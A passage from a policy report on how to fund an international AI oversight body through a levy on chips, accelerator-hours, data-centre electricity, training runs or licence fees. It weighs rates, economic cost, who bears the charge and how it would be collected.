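He calculates that Abilene, when complete, would owe $18 million to $20 million a year at the $2 rate. He expects the electricity charge to raise $1 billion to $5 billion a year worldwide by the end of the decade. If the lower figure assumes the $2 rate and the higher figure the $5 rate, AI facilities would have to use 500 to 1,000 TWh a year, more than all data centres used in 2025. His rates would have raised $290 million to $730 million in 2025, on the 30 per cent estimate. The reference budget falls within that range, but a dividend for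 the whole population would be very small.

Valenti's figures also show how much of a site's metered electricity goes to uses other than the chips. He puts the $2 charge at about 0.2 cents an hour for a single high-end accelerator, which corresponds to a draw of one kilowatt. His figure for Abilene is higher, at about half a cent per chip, because it divides the whole campus's electricity among the chips.

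### Thresholds, capacity and on-site power

The size thresholds in these plans range from 1 to 75 megawatts. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site could run about 1,000 of them at 1 megawatt, 25,000 at 25 megawatts and 75,000 at 75 megawatts. Inspectors would have to monitor many sites below Alberta's threshold, because the treaty drafts cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

A threshold gives companies a reason to build several small sites. Alberta and Valenti both counter this by adding together the capacity of related sites. Alberta also counts the whole building when several companies share it. In Mondaq's example, an operator that uses 10 megawatts in a 100-megawatt facility has to pay the levy on its equipment there.

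A threshold near Virginia's seems better for an oversight levy. Even at $3.44 per megawatt-hour, a 1-megawatt site running all year would owe only about $30,000, and its utility could add the charge to an existing bill. With a lower threshold, companies would also gain less by splitting sites.

Governments could charge for connected capacity, the maximum power a site may draw, instead of the energy it uses. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average load of about 55 gigawatts. If they use 60 per cent of their capacity on average, they have about 92 gigawatts connected, and a charge of roughly $5,400 per megawatt a year would raise the reference budget. A site with 100 megawatts would owe $540,000 a year whether its chips were busy or idle. Revenue would be steadier than under an energy charge, including during a halt, but a new data centre would start paying before all its chips had arrived.

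Faivre and Cen explain that a charge on energy encourages companies to use less, while a charge on reserved capacity encourages steadier use. They also describe an electricity tariff in Ohio that combines the two. Large data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. At a levy of $1.03 per megawatt-hour, a site that contracts for 100 megawatts but averages 50 would owe about $450,000 a year for the energy it used, or about $770,000 with an 85 per cent minimum. The levy would then have a floor but still rely on the utility's meter readings.

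On-site generation is harder to charge because the utility's meter doesn't record it. Virginia taxes this power at the same rate as grid power. Operators pay the tax directly each month and report their generation every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the State Corporation Commission.

Alberta's zero rate makes sense for a province short of grid capacity. Mondaq reports that data centres had asked to connect more than 20,000 megawatts by September 2025, while the province's peak demand was about 12,000 megawatts and the grid could take only about 1,200 megawatts of large new demand in the near term. But the zero rate also affects what companies build, and the Rural Municipalities of Alberta, an association of local governments, warns that communities expecting new grid-connected power plants may now be less likely to get them.

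An oversight levy should follow Virginia and cover electricity that doesn't come from the grid, because a chip powered by a gas turbine next door needs as much inspection as one powered by the grid. Valenti's rule that the utility account holder pays would need an addition for sites without a utility account. The operator should install a sealed meter on each generator and let inspectors read it, which would also help them check what the operator declares about the site's computing.

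## Charging declared training runs

A levy on training runs would charge only the companies whose work the agreement is meant to control, whereas a levy on chips or electricity would also charge banks and weather services. Developers would declare each large run, state how much computation it took, and pay for every operation.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives further reasons to measure training this way. Developers can estimate a run's computation before it starts, and the runs cost so much that few companies attempt them. The study recommends thresholds that catch only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so very few developers would pay a levy set at that level.

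### Two ways to count a run

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, describes two ways to estimate a run's total. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

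The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues made a more detailed calculation that allows for the extra computation needed to process long texts. They got 4.06 × 10^25 (10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a difference of about 6 per cent.

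Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If they averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the run would have taken about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days:

16,384 × 5.9 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An auditor can therefore check one method against the other. If the data centre's records showed the same chips training for 100 days, the developer would have to explain the 32-day difference.

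The share of peak speed is the hardest of these numbers to confirm from outside. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for most language models, so an auditor who knew only the chips and the dates could be wrong by a factor of three. They still prefer the hardware method for regulation because it doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design, but recommend that developers report both figures. Averages for the whole cluster would be enough, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, and nobody could usefully audit a separate log for each chip.

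The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. That is reasonable for a threshold, since a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is well above 10^25 even with that error. But if every FLOP is charged, under-reporting within the margin reduces revenue. If all developers reported the lowest figure allowed, a levy meant to raise $500 million would raise about $385 million.

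### What developers already have to declare

Several laws already use training computation to decide which developers must file documents.

| Law | Applies to | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks, and records of how it estimated the FLOP |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each model, and a risk framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
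| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits for companies with revenue above $500 million |

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model is general-purpose. At 10^25 FLOP it presumes "systemic risk", according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer must then notify the EU's AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

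The two weeks begin when the developer meets the threshold or learns that it will. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows this one to three weeks before the main training starts, and they recommend that it send an initial notice once it has allocated computing to the run. A state could collect a deposit with that notice and settle the balance after the run.

California's threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with less than $500 million in revenue need only publish a simpler report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier model. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI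 Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois largely follows California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The main thing it adds to their requirements is an audit, which begins in 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A tax office could use these filings to identify who should pay, but many of them wouldn't include enough information to calculate how much. The text published by the New York State Senate requires reports on a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risks, but not on the computation used. Two developers whose models took 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP could file the same documents, although under a levy the second would owe ten times as much as the first. The EU's records of the estimate are closer to what a tax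 office would need, and Illinois's auditors could check such records if the law required them.

### About $17 million a run

Suppose developers in the participating states declare 30 runs a year, averaging 10^26 FLOP. Each run would have to contribute:

$500 million ÷ 30 ≈ $17 million

The levy works out to about $167,000 per 10^24 FLOP. At this rate, the charge for training Llama 3.1 405B would have been $6.3 million under the simple formula or $6.8 million under the detailed one.

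The charge would add 12 per cent to the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, compared with about a quarter of 1 per cent for a charge on all accelerator-hours. Such a run takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. The percentage is higher because the charge falls on far fewer hours. Thirty such runs take about 2.1 billion H100-hours, or 2 per cent of the 105 billion that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply in a year.

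The number of runs and their average size are both assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Runs a year | Average size | Average charge | Share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | 36% |
| 30 | 10^26 FLOP | $17 million | 12% |
| 100 | 10^26 FLOP | $5 million | 3.6% |
| 30 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $17 million | 2.4% |

Forecasts of the number of large models vary widely. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues projected how many models in total would have been trained above 10^25 FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for a finance ministry to set a rate.

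The size of training runs is somewhat easier to predict. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, a 2026 successor to Llama 3.1 405B would take between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The average of 10^26 FLOP may therefore be too low. If it is, the levy would be a smaller share of the cost.

Growth on that scale would also leave the oversight body dependent on a few companies. The developer of a single run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would owe $100 million, a fifth of the reference budget. If the developer postponed the run from December to January, the money would arrive in the next financial year. Most of these runs would not take place under a halt.

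The rental price of chips also affects the burden, and it would affect which runs are charged if lawmakers set the threshold in dollars. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A run of just over 10^26 FLOP would qualify if chips rented for $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $70 million and fall outside the law.

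### Efficient methods pay less

A developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the FLOP would pay half the levy, even though the model would need just as much oversight. This is a problem for a levy meant to fund oversight, though it would be a success for an environmental tax. The levy also adds to the reward for finding methods that need less computing, and those methods make it easier to train capable models on clusters too small for inspectors to notice. The extra incentive is probably minor, since developers already save far more on chips than they would on the levy.

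So far, developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so total computation has kept rising. Erben and colleagues describe two ways this could change. Efficiency could improve faster than spending on training grows, or developers could stop training new base models and instead improve old ones with further training that uses little computation. In either case, revenue from the levy would fall while the models continued to improve.

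The rules for counting operations can also change the charge. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models, which would cut the charge on such a run from $17 million to about $450,000. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and a levy should do the same.

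### Where a run begins and ends

Developers usually continue training a model after the main run. They fine-tune it on selected examples, and many use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. The main run takes most of the computation in many cases, but Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the budget for its R1 model on later training. The whole model cost $17 million, so a levy on the main run alone would leave out more than $3 million of spending.

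Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. During this kind of training, the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does for customers. A developer could also later train on some of its customers' conversations, so the law would have to specify whether the computation behind those conversations then counts as part of a training run.

The European Commission has rules for several of these cases:

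- If a developer trains on private data that another model generated, the computation used to generate the data counts, including any data it discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count all 100.
- If it merges several models, it counts the training of each.
- In distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one, the training of the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller.
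- Tests of the finished model and failed experiments don't count.

These rules help a regulator judge how capable a model might be, but some of them would work badly in a levy. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them. Under the merging rule, the combined model counts as 10^26 FLOP and the developer owes $17 million, even if it has already paid $1.7 million for each of the ten. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model when a developer builds a new one from existing parts, which would reduce the bill to $1.7 million. A levy should charge for each FLOP once, so neither amount is right.

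Distillation raises the opposite problem. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a country outside the agreement, then use its outputs to train a smaller one at home, in a participating state, with 10^25 FLOP. That state would collect less than $2 million on the second model and nothing on the first.

A levy also needs a rule for modified models. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If a levy copied this rule, a company could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and avoid paying $5 million.

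A levy could avoid most disputes about where a run ends by having each developer report every quarter the total FLOP it had used for training, across all its models, and pay on that total. Merged models and later fine-tuning would then need no special treatment. Officials would still have to separate training from inference, which a charge on all accelerator-hours would not require.

### Taxing the training data

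Some advocates of slower AI development have proposed taxing the data that developers use in training. Their tax would depend on both the size of the model and the amount of data:

fee = parameters × bytes of data × rate − allowance

The fee can't fall below zero, so small models would owe nothing. A developer that continued training an existing model would pay the fee for all the data used to train it, old and new, minus the fee for the old data. Splitting the training into stages would therefore save nothing, as long as records of past training stayed with the model.

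The proposal sets the rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what its training cost. At the same rate and with no allowance, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents. The tax is meant to stop general models while leaving narrow ones alone, so it would raise little if it worked.

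Its advocates considered a steeper formula, in which the fee rises much faster than model size. They preferred the simple one because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. If a discovery halved the number of parameters such a model needs, the simple fee would fall by half, while a steep one might almost disappear.

For an ordinary language model, the data tax is close to a charge on FLOP, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and the number of bytes rises with the number of tokens. The two charges differ when a developer trains on the same data repeatedly. One model in the European Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times. A FLOP charge would count every pass, but the data tax would count the text only once.

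Data is also harder to define than computation. Faivre and Cen put the training set of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same size as the one in the example, at about 240 billion tokens, or about 1 terabyte at roughly four bytes per token. The 45 terabytes probably include text that OpenAI collected and then filtered out. The tax on this model would be $1 billion if based on 45 terabytes, but about $22 million if based on 1 terabyte.

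Critics of the proposal object that AI training differs from carbon pollution, which does about the same harm per tonne whoever emits it. The first company to train a model at a new level of ability creates more risk than later companies that copy it. One suggested remedy is to tax only models near the frontier. Critics also warn that developers could move to a country without the tax, or train a large system as several small ones and join them afterwards. Advocates of the tax doubt that splitting a system would work for the most capable ones, which may have to be large during training.

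Another objection is that taxes on harm are most useful when there are millions of polluters, whereas perhaps 20 companies at most can advance general AI. With so few, an international body could require permission for each large model. The levy doesn't need to deter anyone, so the argument about harm matters less. But if developers need permission anyway, the body could charge for it.

### A flat licence fee

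New York will soon charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. The law published by the New York State Senate bars them from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of administering the law. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois will also charge a fee with the disclosure statement it requires, starting in January 2027, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

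New York sets its charges by dividing up the office's costs, so the office's income doesn't rise or fall with the amount of training. The law requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether to base them on revenue, computation or something else.

If 20 developers split the reference budget equally, each would pay $25 million a year. That would be 5 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $50 billion. A fee set by revenue band would be fairer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York already identifies large developers by revenue, after dropping an earlier test based on computing.

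A licence fee has an advantage over a charge per FLOP, because a licensed developer gains nothing by understating a run. Under the per-FLOP charge, a developer that reported 7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 would save $5 million. The fee still gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there, or to claim that they have.

Both charges give developers an incentive to hide training runs. Declaring a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a developer $17 million, while hiding the same run from a charge on all accelerator-hours would save only about $340,000. Existing penalties are too small to offset this incentive. According to Carahsoft, the Illinois penalty for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York's civil penalty for a missing or false document is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An international levy would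 need penalties of several times the unpaid amount and inspectors who can find undeclared runs.

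## Setting the rate and judging its economic cost

Any one of the four bases could raise the reference budget of $500 million a year, but the rates required differ greatly as a share of the price of what is taxed.

| What the levy charges | Rate | Price | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | $27 per H100-equivalent | $31,000 for an H100 | 0.09% |
| Accelerator-hours | 0.48 cents an hour | $2 an hour | 0.24% |
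| Data-centre electricity | $1.03 per megawatt-hour | $80 per megawatt-hour | 1.3% |
| Declared training runs | $17 million for 10^26 FLOP | $140 million of computing | 12% |

The electricity rate adds only about a tenth of a cent to the price of a $2 accelerator-hour, so it is lighter than it looks. The training rate is heavy because it is spread over so few hours.

The $500 million reference budget is a small bill for the industry as a whole. Understanding AI puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of the reference budget in about five hours.

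### Three ways to set the rate

Governments could write the rate into the treaty. Payers would then know years ahead what they would owe, but the oversight body couldn't predict its income. A fixed $27 on new chips would bring in $1.25 billion after a year in which deliveries grew 2.5-fold, and $250 million after a year in which they halved. Correcting the rate would mean amending the treaty, which could take years.

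They could instead fix the budget and recalculate the rate every year:

rate = (budget + past shortfall − past surplus) ÷ forecast base

If the body needs $500 million, has $50 million left over and expects deliveries of 20 million H100-equivalents, the rate is $22.50.

The EU already pays for supervision in roughly this way. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms and search engines for the work of supervising them. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a service qualifies if 10 per cent of the EU's population visits it each month, and the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026.

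Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the European Commission estimates its costs for the coming year, divides them among the services and adjusts each share based on the service's number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income. When a company reaches that cap, the others pay the rest of its share. Any surplus or deficit goes into a later year's estimate.

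The forecasts can be far off. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to its *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026). It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account in its estimate for 2027. The companies paid the full €54.8 million for 2026 by the deadline, whereas the IAEA's member states do not all pay in full and on time.

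They also went to court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those individual decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a general rule adopted under the main law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the judges found no error in the duty to pay. They kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could fix the method. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, among eleven pending cases about the fee. The newer cases challenge the user figures and the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

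The agreement establishing an oversight levy should itself specify the counting method, meaning the formula for H100-equivalents, the source of the forecast and the date on which officials take it. If these details first appear in a tax bill, the largest payers will litigate.

The EU's cap of 0.05 per cent of net income would be harder to apply. Under that cap, a levy could raise $500 million only if the payers had combined profits of at least $1 trillion. A company with no profit would presumably owe nothing, so if OpenAI made a loss, other companies would pay for the supervision of ChatGPT.

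The remaining method is to base the rate on the harm that computing does, but nobody has a usable estimate of that harm per chip or per hour. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), points out that the right rate might even be negative. Chipmakers learn from experience and AI leads to inventions elsewhere, and if other people get much of the benefit, the textbook answer is a subsidy. He doubts that anyone knows enough to design such a subsidy.

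A narrower version would charge each site for the inspection it requires. Ramzanali lists a similar aim for AI taxes, making data centres bear the costs they impose on communities. Charging by site would favour the biggest companies for no good reason, because resident inspectors and equipment cost about $2.6 million a year at each large site in the reference budget, whatever its size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pay $26 a year for each one, while a site with 10,000 would pay $260.

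Recalculating the rate every year suits an oversight levy best, because the oversight body knows its budget but is uncertain how much computing the levy will cover. The formula adjusts the rate to raise the budgeted amount.

### The case against taxing computing

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the most careful objection to such a levy. It relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result on production efficiency, under which a government that needs revenue should tax what people finally consume, not the inputs firms use to produce it.

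Suppose a delivery company can plan its routes with $100 of computing or $105 of staff time. A 10 per cent tax on computing raises its cost to $110, so the company uses staff. Planning the same routes now takes $105 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing from the company. If the government had taxed the customer's delivery instead, the company would have kept using computing, the cheaper method.

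Chips and data centres are also capital, and investors fund them only if they expect a minimum return. Korinek and Lockwood call this minimum the normal return and argue that taxing it reduces investment. They would rather tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt business use. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

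They do see a role for compute taxes much later, if AI systems come to own most capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. A halt is meant to prevent such systems. Their paper also excludes taxes meant to reduce harm, so it isn't an argument against restricting AI.

Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for the companies that produce computing. If a chipmaker earns more than investors needed to justify their investment, for example because it has little competition, a government can tax the excess without discouraging that investment. Nvidia is the obvious candidate for such a tax. If a fifth of its $430 billion in yearly data-centre sales were excess profit, a tax of about 0.6 per cent on that excess would fund the oversight body.

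It is hard to know whether it is a fifth. High profits today may be the reward for a risky investment ten years ago, and taxing them would discourage the next such investment. Excess profits would also be an unstable tax base, since a competitor or a halt could wipe them out. A charge of $27 per H100-equivalent falls on every chip, whether or not the seller earns an unusual profit, so it is not a substitute for this tax.

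### Why the size of the rate matters

The standard approximation for the waste that a tax causes is:

efficiency loss ≈ ½ × e × t² × B

Here B is spending on the taxed good, t is the tax rate, and e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The rate is squared because a higher tax makes more companies switch to a costlier method, and the worst of those switches waste more money. At a rate of 0.14 per cent, the delivery company's computing costs $100.14, so it has no reason to bring in staff.

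The table uses Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to July 2026, equivalent to $356 billion a year. It assumes e is 1 and ignores the fall in revenue as sales shrink.

| | 0.14% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | $35.6 billion |
| Efficiency loss | $350,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Loss per dollar raised | 0.07 cents | 5 cents |

The second rate is about 71 times the first, but it causes a loss about 5,100 times as large. Even if purchases were three times as sensitive to price, the loss at 0.14 per cent would be only about $1 million a year.

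A levy on a narrow base is much less efficient. Thirty training runs at $140 million each come to $4.2 billion of computing, and a 12 per cent levy on that would waste about $30 million by the same formula.

The approximation has a weakness that favours the critics. It assumes that the government starts from no tax at all. If existing taxes already add a share T to the price, companies have already made the cheapest switches, and each further one costs more:

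extra loss ≈ e × B × (T × t + ½ × t²)

With T at 10 per cent, a 0.14 per cent levy causes an extra loss of about $50 million, or 10 cents per dollar raised, which is no longer trivial.

Taxes may take close to 10 per cent of revenue at some American data centres. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, uses a Tax Foundation model in which taxes take between 24 and 80 per cent of a data centre's profit, depending on location. At the model's 15 per cent profit margin, that is 3.6 to 12 per cent of revenue. Some of this is tax on land, which discourages investment less than a tax on equipment does.

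Other parts of the tax system have the opposite effect. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes how the US subsidises companies that borrow to build AI data centres. Korinek and Lockwood explain that when a company can deduct both its interest and the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out, its tax rate on a new investment can fall below zero. If the net effect of the tax system were to cut the price of computing by 5 per cent, a small levy would reduce waste by about $25 million a year. Nobody seems to have calculated this net effect for AI computing worldwide, so the estimate runs from a modest gain to a loss of perhaps a tenth of the revenue. The taxes that governments would otherwise use to pay their dues also cause some waste.

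### Which objections survive

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity, burden smaller firms and push investment abroad. The productivity argument is much weaker for a levy this small. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports a Capital Economics estimate that a 10 per cent yearly drop in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off US growth. If a 0.24 per cent charge reduced spending by 0.24 per cent, growth would fall by about 0.002 points. A small firm that rents $10,000 of computing a year would pay $24.

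A charge of that size also gives companies little reason to build abroad, since local taxes already differ so much between American cities. It would matter more if the rate rose, or if a non-party also offered cheap power and the levy made the difference. ITIF's other two arguments, that AI won't cause mass unemployment and that the tax base isn't eroding, concern taxes meant to replace lost wages and don't apply to a charge that pays inspectors.

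Michel, of the Cato Institute, applies Senator Wyden's proposed 3 per cent tax on revenue to the model data centre, which has revenue of $220 million and a profit of $33 million. The tax takes $6.6 million, or 20 per cent of the profit. In Santa Clara County, where existing taxes take 80 per cent of the profit, nothing would be left. Michel assumes the data centre does not raise its prices, so his result is the worst case for the operator.

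| Rate on revenue | Charge | Share of profit | Total in Santa Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | $0.5 million | 1.6% | 82% |
| 3% | $6.6 million | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | $22 million | 67% | 147% |

An oversight levy would not eliminate anyone's profit, but Michel's complaint applies whatever the levy's rate. A charge on revenue takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable operators, and those making a loss still have to pay. A charge per chip or per hour does the same. Designers have to accept this if they want the levy to keep raising money in a bad year.

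Writing for the Tax Policy Center in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that no AI tax can both slow the technology and raise a lot of money, and warn that such taxes would do little about the US national debt. Albrecht makes a related point about funding a basic income, quoting Korinek's remark that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". An inspectorate, however, needs only a little money. Gordon and Patel also warn that more efficient training shrinks the tax base, which does count against a charge on training runs.

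Albrecht's argument that costs multiply along a supply chain is stronger, but it applies to several charges on the same computing, not to a single charge. If three resellers in turn each add a markup of 20 per cent, a levy of half a cent becomes about 0.9 cents, but it remains the same percentage of the price because the price of the computing grows in the same proportion. Separate charges do add up. One party might charge for a chip on delivery, a second might charge for its hours after the owner moves it, and a US state might tax its electricity. Each tax looks small to the government that sets it, but the extra waste it causes depends on all the others.

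The agreement can prevent part of this by choosing one base and requiring every party to honour the registry's record that a chip's levy has been paid, but parties could still add their own taxes, as Virginia already has.

The hardest objection to answer is that a small levy may not stay small. Once companies file returns and governments have a working definition of an accelerator, raising the rate takes little effort, and finance ministries will have other uses for the money. Doubling the budget to $1 billion would quadruple the loss in the simple formula to $1.4 million, which is still tolerable. But a government that raised the levy to 10 per cent would cause the damage critics describe.

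The agreement could cap the rate at, say, 0.5 per cent of the price of a new chip, and require the body to deduct any surplus from the next year's charge, as the EU does. At that cap, the levy would raise about $1.8 billion from Nvidia's sales in the example. The cap would also limit how far the body could raise the rate if a halt shrank the base, so negotiators shouldn't set it too close to the starting rate.

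### Who would bear the cost

Economists estimate how buyers and sellers share the cost of a tax from how strongly each side reacts to a change in price:

buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The demand and supply responses are the percentage changes in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose the demand response is 1. If factories are full and the supply response is only 0.25, buyers bear 20 per cent of the levy, or $100 million. If chipmakers can later expand freely and the supply response rises to 4, buyers bear 80 per cent, or $400 million.

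Supply looks tight at present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. This suggests that a charge on new chips would at first mostly reduce the chipmakers' margins. However, memory prices are indirect evidence of how much of a tax Nvidia would pass on.

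A yearly fee on installed chips would initially fall on their owners, because the chips already exist and an owner who switched some off to save $25 each would lose thousands of dollars in rent. Over time, investors would buy slightly fewer chips, rents would rise a little, and customers would bear part of the cost. If a halt stopped new deliveries, owners would probably continue to bear most of the cost.

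Albrecht argues that a tax on mobile capital ultimately falls on workers, because investment leaves and wages drop. That may be true of a tax large enough to move investment, but this levy is too small to do that.

Ordinary taxpayers would still bear some of the cost, because companies can normally deduct a tax like this from their taxable profit. At the US federal rate of 21 per cent, each $100 of levy would reduce a profitable company's income tax by $21. If American companies paid $350 million, the Treasury could lose up to about $73 million. Congress could forbid the deduction, but the amount may be too small to justify a political fight.

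### Universities and small users

Universities will ask for an exemption, but the levy is probably too small to stop any of their research, which weakens the case for one. A university that bought 500 H100s for $15.5 million would pay a levy of $13,500. A student who rented one H100 for 100 hours would pay an extra 48 cents on a $200 bill.

Exempting universities could cost more than it saved, because a company might buy chips through a university laboratory and rent them back, and somebody would have to check for this. A single inspection visit costs $23,000 in the reference budget, more than the university's whole levy. If governments want to help researchers, they could charge universities the levy and give them a grant of the same size. The chips would stay in the records, and the chipmaker wouldn't have to judge which buyers qualified for an exemption.

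Small users need relief from paperwork more than from the charge. If the chip designer pays the levy on delivery, buyers file nothing. A yearly fee would need to exempt small owners, and the drafts' monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is too low a cutoff, because at $25 per H100-equivalent an owner of 17 would have to file a return to pay $425.

A better minimum might be 200 chips, but it should work as an allowance for every owner. If the fee applied to every chip once an owner reached 200, adding the 200th would trigger a $5,000 fee. With an allowance, the owner would pay nothing for the first 200 and $25 for the 201st. If 5,000 owners each used the full allowance, this would exempt 1 million H100-equivalents from a stock of 30 million, and the yearly fee would rise from $16.70 to $17.20. Companies under common ownership would have to share one allowance.

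Exemptions by purpose are riskier. Albrecht expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modelling and national security, and calls each exemption a lobbying target. Exempting a fifth of the base would raise the rate for everyone else by a quarter, from $27 to $34 on new chips. Payers could afford that. The greater danger is that an owner who doesn't have to pay will claim it doesn't have to register either, and military users will press that claim hardest. Owners exempt from payment should therefore still have to register.

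## Collecting the money nationally and transferring it

The oversight body will have no courts to enforce payment, so the levy depends on national law. An agreement could use that law in three ways. Under direct payment, each party requires the firms on its territory to pay the oversight body. Under a common levy, each party collects the same charge from its firms and forwards the proceeds. Under a quota, the oversight body bills each government according to its country's share of the world's AI computing, and the government decides how to raise the money.

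### Firms paying the oversight body

Direct payment already exists for oil. Under the 1992 Fund Convention, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into a fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. Governments report how much each company received, and the fund invoices the companies. The money never enters a national treasury, so no parliament has to vote on it each year.

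The United States never joined that fund, and it has fought a larger scheme of the same kind. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a plan to price ships' greenhouse gas emissions. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains that ships burning fuel that is too dirty would pay a fee directly into an IMO fund. According to the paper, the US objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends. The plan would cost each American about $15 a year by 2030. An oversight levy would cost about $1, but the lower cost wouldn't resolve an objection to who collects the money.

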